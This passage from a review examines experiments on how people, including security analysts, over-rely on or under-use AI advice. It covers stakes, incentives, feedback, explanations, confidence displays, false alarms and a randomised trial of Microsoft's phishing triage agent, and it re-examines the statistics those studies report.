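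## Experiments on stakes, explanations and forced checks

Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulated analysts always followed the recommendation, but real people don't, and experiments outside security have tested what changes their behaviour. A security centre would want to know whether people check an assistant more carefully when errors would do more harm, and which displays, rules or rewards help them tell right advice from wrong rather than just making them accept more or less advice overall.

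### Why difficulty and stakes have to be separated

Dangerous decisions are often also hard, so a study that compares them with easy, harmless ones varies both stakes and difficulty. Ibrahim and colleagues describe reliance as depending on how likely people think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and how much they value the outcomes. Difficulty mainly affects how likely people think they are to be right, while stakes affect the value of the outcomes.

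Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, combine these in one formula, building on earlier work by Bansal and colleagues. A person sees the AI's answer and either accepts it or solves the problem alone. A right answer earns a reward, a wrong one incurs a penalty, and solving takes effort either way. Accepting is then the better choice when

P(AI is right) ≥ P(person is right) − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

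The last term is the amount of accuracy a person will give up to avoid the effort. Some invented figures for an analyst show how it works:

| Alert | Analyst right alone | Effort | Reward + penalty | Accepts an assistant that is right at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, low stakes | 90% | $10 | $50 | 70% of the time |
| Easy, high stakes | 90% | $10 | $1,000 | 89% |
| Hard, low stakes | 70% | $20 | $50 | 30% |
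| Hard, high stakes | 70% | $20 | $1,000 | 68% |

Higher stakes raise the analyst's delegation threshold, and greater difficulty lowers it. An experiment comparing hard, high-stakes alerts with easy, low-stakes ones would therefore find almost the same threshold for both, 68% and 70% respectively. Researchers might conclude that neither factor matters, although each moves the threshold by 19 to 40 points.

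The formula counts only the rewards and penalties that fall on the analyst. If a wrong isolation costs the company $50,000 but has no effect on the analyst's pay or reputation, the analyst has no new reason to check. The formula also assumes that people know both probabilities. Pressure may make them doubt their own judgement, which would lower the threshold while the higher stakes raise it.

Most of the evidence on difficulty fits the formula. Raees and Papangelis list task difficulty among the factors that made reliance less appropriate, and note that people without expertise rely more on AI advice as tasks become more complex. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) cites four earlier studies that link harder tasks to stronger over-reliance.

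In their own experiment, Figliè and colleagues gave 134 industrial decision-makers three tasks of increasing complexity to do with either a dashboard or a conversational assistant built on a language model. The assistant reduced mental workload overall and saved time on the less demanding tasks, but both advantages shrank as complexity increased. Participants did not prefer the assistant as the sole basis for later decisions. The researchers asked participants how much they intended to rely on each system but did not record whether they accepted wrong answers, so the results cannot show over-reliance.

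### Money at stake on every answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports the largest experiments on stakes. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that their language model almost always got wrong.

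In three of the five experiments, with 2,508 participants in total, they randomly varied both access to the AI and the stakes. With stakes, participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. Study 2 explained the payments once, Study 3 repeated them with every question, and Study 4 displayed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request. Each cell shows the result without stakes and then with them:

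| | Study 2 | Study 3 | Study 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for advice, out of 6 | 5.44 → 4.93 | 5.27 → 4.53 | Always shown |
| Right answers, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
| Right answers, without AI | 28% → 33% | 28% → 27% | 27% → 27% |
| Declined to answer, with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| Declined to answer, without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |

Even 10 cents made people ask for advice less often and get more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere. If many had used a search engine because of the stakes, people without the AI should also have improved, but in Studies 3 and 4 they did not. Participants with access to the AI more likely improved because they followed it less.

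The effect was small compared with that of having the AI at all. In Study 3, with stakes, participants without the AI answered 27% of questions correctly, declined 41% and got 32% wrong, losing an average of about 3 cents over six questions. Participants with the AI answered 16% correctly, declined 8% and got 76% wrong, losing about 36 cents. Declining cost nothing, and almost everyone with access to the AI would have earned more by declining more often. In a SOC, the equivalent is passing an alert to a more experienced colleague, which an analyst may be less inclined to do after the assistant gives a fluent answer.

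The advice was nearly always wrong, so following less of it was bound to improve accuracy. The experiments therefore cannot show whether stakes make people better at telling good advice from bad or just less willing to follow advice, in which case the 10 cents might have led them to reject good advice too.

The cost-benefit explanation appeared earlier in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), which reports that a larger bonus for doing a task properly reduced over-reliance and attributes this to the greater value of engaging with the task. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people relied less on automated aids when held accountable for accuracy.

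### A larger bonus and an imagined illness

Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, found the opposite. The 52 participants looked at images of invented creatures made of blocks and decided whether each was healthy or had a bone disease. They judged 40 images alone, then again in a different order with recommendations from an AI that was right on 28 and wrong on 12.

Johnson raised the stakes with a larger bonus and a more serious imaginary disease. The low-stakes group expected a bonus of £1.50 and read that the disease was mild. The high-stakes group expected £4.50 and read that the disease was life-threatening and the treatment invasive. Everyone received £4.50, but participants learned this only at the end, so the money was a real incentive while they worked.

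With the AI's help, the high-stakes group took 0.44 standard deviations longer over each decision than the other group. They were no more accurate overall, and they gave more wrong answers on the images where the AI was wrong (r = 0.27, a small to medium effect). The median share of correct first answers that people kept against wrong advice, called relative self-reliance, was 33% in the high-stakes group and 42% in the other, but this difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

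The high-stakes group disagreed with the AI less, even though the payment rules gave it a stronger financial reason to disagree. The low-stakes bonus shrank if accuracy fell below 75% and disappeared at 60%, while the high-stakes bonus shrank below 90% and disappeared at 75%. Someone who copied the AI on every image would have been right 70% of the time and earned about two-thirds of the low-stakes bonus, but none of the high-stakes one.

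Johnson suggests that the task left people unsure of their own judgement and that, under pressure, they deferred to the AI, perhaps to share the responsibility. Participants also had to choose a diagnosis, so anyone who doubted both themselves and the AI had no safe choice. Those in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments could decline to answer.

The experiment is weak evidence for a general rule because it was small and it isn't clear that the high-stakes group felt more was at stake. Both groups rated the task's importance at a median of 5 out of 5. The estimates support a weaker claim than Johnson's conclusion that people deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated. In the low-stakes group, taking one standard deviation longer multiplied the odds of keeping a right answer against wrong advice by 3.09. In the high-stakes group the multiplier was 3.09 × 0.32, or about 1, so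 the extra time made almost no difference.

Payments tied to single answers reduced reliance on AI in large experiments. In Johnson's small experiment, a bonus for overall accuracy combined with a frightening story increased over-reliance. A manager who tells analysts that an alert is critical creates conditions closer to Johnson's experiment, unless the analysts are also accountable for the individual decision and can pass it to someone else.

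### Feedback and rewards

An intervention improves discrimination only if it widens the gap between how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. Of the combinations tested in recent experiments, a reward with immediate feedback widened this gap the most.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. Participants could consult a chatbot, which Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In their third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. The control group got neither the reward nor the feedback.

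| When participants consulted the chatbot | Control | Reward and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Followed wrong advice | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Gap | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |

In signal detection terms, sensitivity rose from about 0.3 to 1.2. Participants rejected far more wrong advice without losing any of the right advice.

Some of this gain probably came from participants solving the puzzles better themselves. On a puzzle without the chatbot, the rewarded group was right 64.2% of the time and the control group 42.4%. Anyone who works out the correct answer will accept matching advice and reject the rest, whatever they think of the chatbot. Shaw and Nave also did not separate the reward from the feedback, so either might have produced most of the effect.

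Wrong advice still hurt the rewarded group, which got 45.5% of puzzles right when the chatbot was wrong, nearly 19 percentage points less than without the chatbot. These figures include people who never opened the chat on those puzzles.

Immediate feedback also requires a known answer, which a SOC seldom has for closed alerts. To provide such feedback, it would have to mix solved cases into the queue, which would take analysts' time away from live alerts.

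### Paying people to work alone

Holstein and colleagues' formula suggests another remedy, which is to pay people for the effort of solving a problem themselves. They tested this with 180 people, who had five minutes to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. Each photograph came with the AI's answer and one of four confidence levels, from very low to very high.

A third of the participants earned 6 pence for every right answer. Another third earned 3 pence, plus 3 more if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves. The rest earned 3 pence, plus 6 more if they had chosen to solve the photograph themselves when the AI's confidence was low. The researchers chose photographs so that the AI was better on some and people were better on others.

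| | No bonus | Bonus on every photo | Bonus when AI confidence was low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer where the AI was better | 73% | 30% | 52% |
| Accepted it where people were better | 22% | 15% | 13% |
| Right overall | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right where people were better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photos completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonus on every photo mostly made people less likely to accept the AI's advice when they should have followed it. Acceptance fell by 43 points in those cases, but by only 7 points when they should not have followed it. The targeted bonus also discouraged people from accepting good advice, but less so, with drops of 21 and 9 points respectively.

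Acceptance of good advice fell, but accuracy on photographs where the AI was better rose in both bonus groups, from 81.4% to 84.1% in one and 87.1% in the other. Some participants chose to solve a photograph themselves and then selected the AI's answer, and several wrote that they did so to collect the bonus. Matching answers don't prove copying, since people can reach the same answer independently, but they do mean the acceptance figures overstate how often people lost the benefit of good advice.

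The improvements in accuracy are less certain than they appear. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by one point, or 0.09 standard deviations. With 60 people in each group, an ordinary test would give a t-statistic of about 0.5, well below the usual threshold of about 2. Holstein and colleagues report 5.04, from a test that gives some participants more weight than others. The drop in acceptance is far larger and would easily pass an ordinary test.

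The targeted bonus also slowed people down and increased their mental workload. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs gives about 15.4 right answers in five minutes with the targeted bonus and 16.3 with no bonus. In a SOC with a growing queue, one more percentage point of accuracy may not be worth reviewing 7% fewer alerts.

### Confidence displays and hedged wording

A confidence display should let people apply something like Chow's rule, accepting the confident answers and checking the rest. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, participants in the group without a bonus accepted 73% of the AI's answers where the AI was better and 22% where people were better. But every group saw the confidence levels, so the experiment can't isolate their effect. Participants also saw the photograph, and may have rejected the AI's answer because they recognised the object.

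Raees and Papangelis list displaying AI uncertainty among the interventions that had no effect on appropriate reliance, though only one of their 22 experiments tested it. Showing uncertainty scores also does harm if the scores are wrong, and Holstein and colleagues warn that methods for correcting them work better on some models and subjects than on others.

With language models, wording is also a problem. Ibrahim and colleagues write that current models tend to give fluent, confident answers and cannot express uncertainty reliably, and that their certainty is harder to calculate than that of earlier predictive systems. Confident wording seems to make readers more confident too. In Marcoccia and colleagues' Study 2, participants without stakes rated their confidence at an average of 76 out of 100 with the AI and 30 without it, although they were right about a third as often with it. Shaw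 and Nave's participants were no less confident on puzzles where the chatbot was wrong than on those where it was right.

Hedges such as "I'm not sure" help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and hedges 25, and a reader ignores every hedged answer. If the hedges cover 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 10 of the right ones, the reader follows 88% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones. If the assistant hedges the same number at random, the reader follows 75% of each. Random hedges make the reader more sceptical without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, and lead them to ignore 20 right answers.

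### When explanations reduce the cost of checking

An explanation can make advice more persuasive, which raises reliance whether or not the advice is right, or it can make advice easier to check. Easier checking reduces the effort term in Holstein and colleagues' formula. For the hard, low-stakes alert in the first table, an explanation that cut the effort term from $20 to $5 would raise the analyst's threshold from 30% to 60%.

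On this account, explanations should help most when a task is hard to check without them. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* supports this. On hard tasks, explanations that highlighted relevant information reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's prediction. But over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, so a complete test would also measure whether people rejected more of the right advice.

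Experiments that measured both have been less favourable. Raees and Papangelis classify explanations based on features or on similar examples as having no effect on appropriate reliance. The written explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, described earlier, seem mainly to have made people more willing to follow advice in general. Raees and Papangelis also describe experiments by Morrison and colleagues in which the explanation could be wrong when the advice was right, or right when the advice was wrong. People then have to check both the advice and the explanation, and an error in the explanation can lead them to reject good advice.

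Explanations also take time to read. If each takes 30 seconds, an analyst who handles 200 alerts a shift spends an hour and 40 minutes reading them. A link to the decisive log entry would take only seconds to check.

### First answers, delays and deadlines

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can accept advice, for instance by requiring a first answer or delaying the recommendation. They are meant to make people compare the advice with their own view instead of just approving it. Raees and Papangelis count cognitive forcing among the interventions with a positive effect. In the experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, however, requiring a first prediction shifted reliance in a useful direction but did not improve discrimination.

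Marcoccia and colleagues' last two experiments allow a rough comparison between AI advice given on request and advice shown automatically. Without stakes, participants were right 11% of the time when they had to ask for advice and 7% when it appeared automatically. With stakes, the figures were 16% and 14%. Having to ask may therefore offer a little protection, but these were separate experiments with different participants, and the difference is small compared with the drop from the about 27% that people achieved without the AI.

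In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed wrong advice about as often as participants with no time limit (72.3% against 74.6%) and right advice somewhat less often (67.4% against 80.3%), though the difference between these two effects was not statistically significant. Without the chatbot, they were clearly less accurate, answering correctly 32.6% of the time, compared with 46.9% for those with no time limit. Accurate advice was therefore especially valuable to people under time pressure, but they also had less chance to detect wrong advice.

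Requiring analysts to answer first would take a lot of time in a SOC. At 12 alerts an hour, the rate in Erbacher's example, first judgements on 200 alerts would take almost 17 hours. A centre could instead hide the assistant's verdict on a random tenth of alerts, and judging those 20 would take an hour and 40 minutes. This would do little to improve decisions on the other 180, but it would keep analysts in practice and show how often they and the assistant disagree.

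People can also complete a forced check without thinking. Holstein and colleagues removed the AI's answer from the screen once a participant chose to classify a photograph themselves, but some participants then just picked the AI's answer from the 16 options. If a required first answer has no consequences, a busy analyst may enter whatever is quickest and wait for the assistant's answer.

### Warnings and training on known errors

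A general warning that AI makes mistakes contains no information about which answers are wrong, so it can only make people more sceptical. Training analysts on the assistant's known errors, such as the kinds of alert it misjudges, gives them a reason to trust it in some cases and not others.

The 60 disagreements from the earlier measurement example show how different the results could be. In all of them the assistant recommended closing the alert, and most of its 20 errors involved an unfamiliar system. A missed attack counted as a loss of 10 units, and a needless investigation as a loss of 1.

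| | Right advice followed, out of 40 | Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | Right answers | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30 | 8 | 42 | 90 |
| General warning that halves reliance | 15 | 4 | 31 | 65 |
| Training to follow it only on routine alerts | 36 | 4 | 52 | 44 |

The general warning makes the analyst less accurate but still reduces the loss, because missed attacks are so harmful. Relying less on the assistant can therefore be worthwhile even if analysts get no better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Training leads to higher accuracy and a lower loss than the warning, provided the centre knows where the assistant fails and analysts remember this on shift.

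These figures show only what perfect compliance would achieve. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether teaching people how language models fail would restore their willingness to say "I don't know". Raees and Papangelis list a poor first impression of an AI among the influences that made reliance less appropriate, so training that begins with a series of failures might teach analysts to ignore the assistant on tasks it does well. Showing them correct cases along with the errors, in realistic proportions, would be one precaution.

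### When an AI reports a rare condition too often

People may also notice a pattern of errors without anyone pointing it out. The disease-screening study by von Felten and colleagues, described earlier, tested this using class imbalance, where some outcomes are much more common than others in a model's training data. Before the 46 participants began distinguishing between colds, influenza and dengue fever, they read that colds are extremely common and that Europe had recorded only six locally acquired cases of dengue.

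Each participant worked with two models. One was trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease. About nine in ten of the other's training cases were dengue, so it diagnosed dengue far too often. The attack detector in the earlier discussion of rare attacks has a similar fault because its training data contained too many attacks.

Participants judged 60 patients with each model in the two-step design. The researchers chose the patients so that each model was wrong on exactly half of them. The two models therefore appeared equally accurate and differed only in the pattern of their answers.

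| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong first answers corrected when the advice was right | 55% | 12% |
| Right first answers kept when the advice was wrong | 58% | 75% |
| Sum of the two ratios | 1.13 | 0.87 |

With the unbalanced model, people resisted more of the wrong advice but rejected nearly all the right advice. They accepted 12% of the corrections they needed and gave up 25% of the right answers they should have kept. Most of the change was a shift towards self-reliance, but people also seem to have become worse at telling right advice from wrong, since random switching would have made these two rates equal.

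von Felten and colleagues interpret this as aversion to a system whose systematic errors people have detected. The instructions may also have contributed. Patients with dengue were over-represented among the cases shown with the unbalanced model, although participants had read that the disease was very rare in Europe. Someone who took that seriously would reject a diagnosis of dengue even when it was right. Part of the apparent under-reliance may therefore be sensible use of information that did not fit the cases in the experiment.

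Advice from the balanced model reduced the odds that a participant would choose dengue over a cold by about a fifth, whereas advice from the unbalanced model raised them by more than half. Over the 60 patients, the answers people gave before seeing the advice also shifted, towards dengue with the unbalanced model and away from it with the balanced one. The researchers describe this as AI bias reinforcing base-rate neglect, the human tendency to give too little weight to how common something is.

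Both effects could occur together in a SOC. A detector that reports attacks too often may lead analysts to dismiss most of its correct alerts, as Parasuraman and Riley described, and also to see ordinary traffic as more suspicious. Making the detector's output match how often attacks occur would address the cause, but telling analysts to trust it more would not, because half of what they rejected was wrong.

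The experiment's conditions were much less extreme than those of real rare-event monitoring. Participants saw many dengue cases and received wrong advice on every second patient, whereas an analyst may see thousands of harmless alerts for each attack. The result supports the idea that both the pattern and the number of errors matter, but it does not show how large the effect would be with real attacks.

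### Lay participants and short sessions

Most of these results come from people with no professional knowledge of the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments they examined used novices, and that about half acknowledged this as a limitation. Seven used a simulated AI. Tasks involving blocky creatures or distorted photographs are fair to all participants because nobody is an expert on them, but they also remove the knowledge that professionals would use to catch an error. An experienced analyst may know that a server runs a backup at two in the morning, and so reject a recommendation that would convince a novice.

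However, expertise does not always help. Raees and Papangelis report that one experiment associated domain knowledge, among other factors, with less appropriate reliance. Professionals can be overconfident and may reject good advice that conflicts with their habits.

Participants also have less at stake than analysts. A participant may lose 10 cents, while an analyst who misses an attack may have to explain the decision to a manager. Marcoccia and colleagues say that nobody knows whether larger stakes, or stakes to a person's reputation, would have a stronger effect. Professional consequences could encourage analysts to check carefully, but they could also encourage them to follow the assistant so that they can blame it for mistakes.

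The greatest limitation of these experiments is probably their short sessions. Holstein and colleagues' main task lasted five minutes, while an analyst may use the same assistant for months and have time to learn its weaknesses or to stop looking for them. Wrong advice was also common in every experiment described here that controlled how often it appeared. Johnson's participants saw 12 wrong recommendations among 40. If an assistant is right about duplicate alerts 99% of the time, an analyst would have to review about 1,200 such alerts to see 12 errors, and would have a 67% chance of seeing none in the first 40. That analyst lacks the reason to stay alert that people have when they expect an error every few minutes.

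## Experiments with security analysts and stand-ins

Some experiments use the alerts and suspicious emails that security teams handle. Most participants are still students, because working analysts are scarce and their employers can rarely spare them. Only one of the experiments below included more than a dozen professionals.

### What junior analysts check without an assistant

To recognise automation bias, researchers need to know how much evidence analysts check without advice. Kersten, Beelen and colleagues (2025), in *A Field Study to Uncover and a Tool to Support the Alert Investigation Process*, asked five Tier 1 analysts at a commercial SOC to think aloud while they investigated alerts. All five were interns from a master's programme in cybersecurity, with about three months' experience. The researchers gave each of 200 alerts to two analysts, for a total of 400 investigations. Real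 attacks were too rare to study, so the researchers replayed network traffic from ten attacks into the SOC's monitoring system, and this traffic triggered 22 of the 200 alerts.

| Information the analysts looked for | Attack alerts | Other alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the alert matters for this customer | 80% | 49% |
| Earlier or surrounding alerts | 50% | 48% |
| Behaviour of the machine involved | 98% | 97% |
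| Evidence about the attacker and whether the attack succeeded | 89% | 54% |

The analysts nearly always looked at the machine's behaviour, but they looked for related alerts only about half the time, even when the alert came from an attack. They often relied on memory or stopped at one decisive clue. In 24 investigations, they cited a "404" error, which means the requested page did not exist, as a direct reason to dismiss the alert.

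Unaided analysts skip related alerts about half the time, so a log showing that an analyst approved an assistant's verdict without looking at them does not prove automation bias. To find out whether the verdict made people check less, researchers need to compare them with analysts who lack the assistant. Five interns from one centre are too few to set a general baseline, and they may have checked some things without saying so.

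Kersten and colleagues then built a support tool that lists the four kinds of information next to an alert and fetches some of them automatically, but gives no verdict. In a second experiment, four other interns carried out 36 investigations. For attack alerts, the tool helped them gather more of the relevant information with fewer actions. Such a tool reduces the work of checking without offering an answer to copy, though 36 investigations are a small test.

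### What false alarms do to analysts' accuracy

Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested whether people judge alarms less well when more of them are false. They recruited 52 volunteers at an American university, mainly through computing courses and mailing lists, and analysed results from 51. Each volunteer judged 50 alarms about "impossible travel", in which one account logs in from two cities too far apart to travel between in the time separating the logins. A playbook listed typical travel times and gave advice on spotting harmless cases. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The researchers did not tell participants how reliable the detector was or whether their answers were right.

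| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alarms | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| Share of true alarms escalated (median) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Share of escalations that were right (median) | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Total time (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Right decisions (mean) | 75% | 76% |

The first of these shares is the hit rate, which Layman and Roden call sensitivity (not to be confused with d′ in signal detection theory). The second is precision. They report that precision was 47 percentage points lower in the group with more false alarms, though they write this as 47%.

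The base rate explains most of that gap. The 50% group escalated an average of 78% of the true alarms, and its precision of 0.80 implies that it also escalated about 20% of the false ones. At those rates, the same people would have escalated about 5.5 of 7 true alarms and 8.4 of 43 false ones, for a precision of 0.39. That accounts for about 41 of the 47 points. The base rate may explain the whole gap, because the group's average share of correct decisions implies that it escalated about 28% of the false alarms, which would lower the expected precision to 0.31.

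The experiment is therefore weak evidence that false alarms impair judgement, although they certainly waste effort. Two in three of the escalations that a senior analyst receives from the 86% group are harmless, even if the junior analysts in that group are as skilled as those in the other.

It is harder to explain why participants with more false alarms took about 40% longer. Layman and Roden suggest that they put more effort into verifying an unreliable system, or saw too few true alarms to learn what one looks like. But false alarms may also take longer to judge, and the researchers did not compare times for the two kinds of alarm. If a true alarm took 8 seconds and a false one 24, each group's average would be close to what they measured, even if both groups judged each kind of alarm at the same speed.

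Layman and Roden also found no significant difference in the share of true alarms escalated, but this does not rule one out. The average fell from 0.78 to 0.69, and with only seven true alarms per person in the 86% group, one miss changed a person's score by 0.14. They cite an earlier phishing experiment by Sawyer and Hancock in which people detected fewer malicious emails as these became rarer. Layman and Roden suggest that the effect may appear only when true alarms are very rare, as they are in most security centres.

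### A randomised trial of Microsoft's phishing agent

Early trials of AI assistants for security teams were mostly about productivity. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) cites a 2024 study of Microsoft's Security Copilot by Edelman and colleagues as evidence that such assistants make security work faster and more accurate. Bono's own trial is more informative about trust because he planted errors in the AI's output. He works for Microsoft, which sells the product he tested.

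The agent reads emails that employees have reported as suspicious, judges each one malicious or harmless, and gives a short reason. In normal use it closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts review only the others. In the trial, 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft each judged 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 analysts saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI.
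- 56 saw the emails that the agent judged malicious first, along with its verdicts and reasons. Bono told them that about 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" verdicts were correct.
- 59 saw the emails in the agent's order, but without its verdicts or any mention of AI.

Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group if they reviewed only the emails it flagged. This figure is calculated, because all analysts in the trial judged the full queue. If 12 of 100 reported emails are malicious and the agent flags only those 12, skipping the rest alone makes the review about eight times as fast, assuming each email takes equally long. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping the emails that the agent judged harmless, and 17% to its verdicts and explanations.

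Analysts who judged the whole queue took 50.5 minutes with the agent and 56.9 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Those with the agent divided their time differently, spending 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 in the control group. (The paper labels the times per email as seconds, but only minutes add up to the totals.)

The 77% improvement in verdict accuracy refers to the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and rose from 0.53 to 0.93. Both this figure and the 6.5 assume that the agent makes no mistakes, because it was right about all 93 emails in Bono's original collection. Precision was then bound to be perfect, since analysts could produce a false positive only where the agent had already made one. The gains are still large with an agent whose precision and recall are both 80%, close to what Microsoft measured on larger samples.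 F1 then rises by 48%, and if a fifth of the emails are malicious, analysts find 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute.

The recall results are less reassuring. Bono set out to test whether recall would stay close to manual performance, for example within three percentage points. Average recall was 70% with the 80% agent and 79% in the control group. After adjusting for experience, Bono estimates a drop of four points, but the uncertainty runs from a drop of roughly 15 points to a rise of about 8. The trial therefore cannot show that recall stayed within three points of manual performance. Bono concludes that the productivity gains did not reduce protection, because the drop was not statistically significant.

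### What analysts did when the agent was wrong

Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email that the agent called malicious and one malicious email that it called harmless. Bono created these errors by changing the agent's verdict and replacing its reason with one from a similar email. The table shows how often analysts gave the same answer as the agent, and how often the control group gave that answer without seeing the agent's verdict.

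| Agent's verdict | Truth | Same answer, with the agent | Same answer, control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious | Harmless | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless | Harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless | Malicious | 46% | 17% |

The last row shows the clearest sign of over-reliance in any experiment with professional analysts described here. When the agent wrongly cleared a malicious email, 46% of analysts cleared it too, compared with 17% of those who had no agent. The agent also made analysts more likely to clear harmless emails. In signal detection terms, the agent shifted analysts' bias towards clearing emails but left their sensitivity about the same (1.2 with the agent, 1.3 without).

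Bono concludes that analysts did not rubber-stamp the agent's "malicious" verdicts. The extra time they spent on malicious emails supports this, but the comparison on wrong verdicts is weak evidence. Each analyst saw only one wrong verdict, and the data don't rule out an increase of more than 20 points in how often analysts followed it.

Over-reliance was only part of the problem. Analysts also overruled 12% of the agent's correct "malicious" verdicts, and each of those decisions let a malicious email through. Bono's percentages make it possible to estimate the errors per queue under different rules, if analysts behave the same way when they review only some of the emails:

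| Rule | Malicious emails missed, out of 5 | False alarms, out of 20 harmless emails |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Analysts review only "malicious" verdicts (normal use) | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Analysts review only "harmless" verdicts | 0.5 | 3.7 |
| Analysts with the agent review everything | 0.9 | 3.2 |
| Analysts without the agent | 0.9 | 7.1 |

Analysts who reviewed everything caught about half of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared, but they wrongly cleared nearly as many that it had flagged. Overall, they missed almost as many malicious emails as the agent would have missed alone, and they raised three times as many false alarms. Analysts in this trial relied on the agent too much in some cases and too little in others, and each kind of error led to a similar number of missed emails.

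Normal use has the most missed emails in the table. Bono recommends it because analysts tend to agree with "harmless" verdicts anyway, so their review adds little protection and takes time. The first reason fits poorly with his own figures, since analysts caught 54% of the malicious emails that the agent had cleared. The second is stronger. Suppose 5 of every 100 "harmless" verdicts are wrong. At 1.8 minutes each, analysts would spend three hours reviewing all 100 and would catch 2.7 malicious emails, or one every 67 minutes. They would also flag about 13 harmless emails by mistake. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed phishing email does, as the delegation threshold implies.

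Following a wrong verdict also does not prove that an analyst's trust was badly calibrated. Bono paid a bonus for speed and accuracy, with accuracy scored at four points for each malicious email identified and one for each harmless email. With those weights, flagging an email is worthwhile when the probability that it is malicious exceeds 20%. Analysts knew that only about 5% of "harmless" verdicts were wrong, so it was sensible to accept them all unless the email itself gave a reason for suspicion. If a missed malicious email counted 20 times as much as a false alarm, the cut-off would be just under 5%, and accepting them all would no longer be sensible.

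Unlike real errors, the planted ones involved malicious emails that the agent had recognised, and 83% of the control group recognised them too. An email that deceives the agent is probably harder for people as well, so analysts might catch fewer than half of those. The order of the emails may also have contributed to the 29-point difference, because the control group saw the emails in random order while analysts with the agent saw the wrongly cleared one after the flagged emails. The third group could help separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's breakdown of the agent's errors leaves it out.

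### Routine tasks and harder ones

In September 2025, Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* reported that people with a language model did better on routine security tasks but sometimes followed incorrect suggestions on harder ones. This would matter for delegation because it suggests that people rely on AI least appropriately on the hardest tasks. The article describes a study of 21 master's students with a background in security, published in *LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025). Eleven worked unaided and ten could use any language model they liked. The researchers do not mention random assignment, and the unaided group was on average four and a half years older.

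Academic security researchers had graded the six tasks as easy, medium or hard. Students with a language model did better on the easy tasks than unaided students. The difference was largest for a legitimate email, which 88% of students with a language model and 18% of unaided students recognised as harmless. Students with a language model also came closer to the expert order when they ranked six passwords by strength.

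In the two medium tasks, students mostly gave ratings. Those with a language model rated four policies against unauthorised logins as more effective than those without one did. When they judged responses to an incident, they favoured isolating the affected machines and disabling the compromised accounts, and were more critical of cutting off everyone's internet access or waiting for the next maintenance window. Their ratings also varied less. Both groups did well on the medium questions with one right answer.

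The hard tasks included matching four defences to four threats:

| Defence | Best match | Unaided | With a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy (spare systems and copies) | Ransomware | 55% | 100% |
| Deception technology (decoy systems) | Long-running intrusion by a skilled attacker | 55% | 100% |
| Automated response | Flood of traffic meant to disable a service | 45% | 50% |
| Sharing threat intelligence | Zero-day exploit | 45% | 50% |

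Pekaric and colleagues say that students with a language model often applied redundancy to the wrong threats, but their chart shows that all ten matched it to ransomware, which the researchers consider a good fit. The group with language models did at least as well on every row if the last match, which follows by elimination, is also right. The evidence of harm comes mainly from one single-choice question, on which several students with a language model chose another defence instead of the correct answer, sharing threat intelligence. The researchers did not report what the models recommended to each student, so they could not count how often someone followed a wrong suggestion.

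If each student used each threat once, the chart shows that the ten students with language models gave only two different sets of answers, with five students giving each set. In a SOC, a second analyst who consults the same model may repeat the first analyst's mistake, so their agreement would be weak evidence that they are right.

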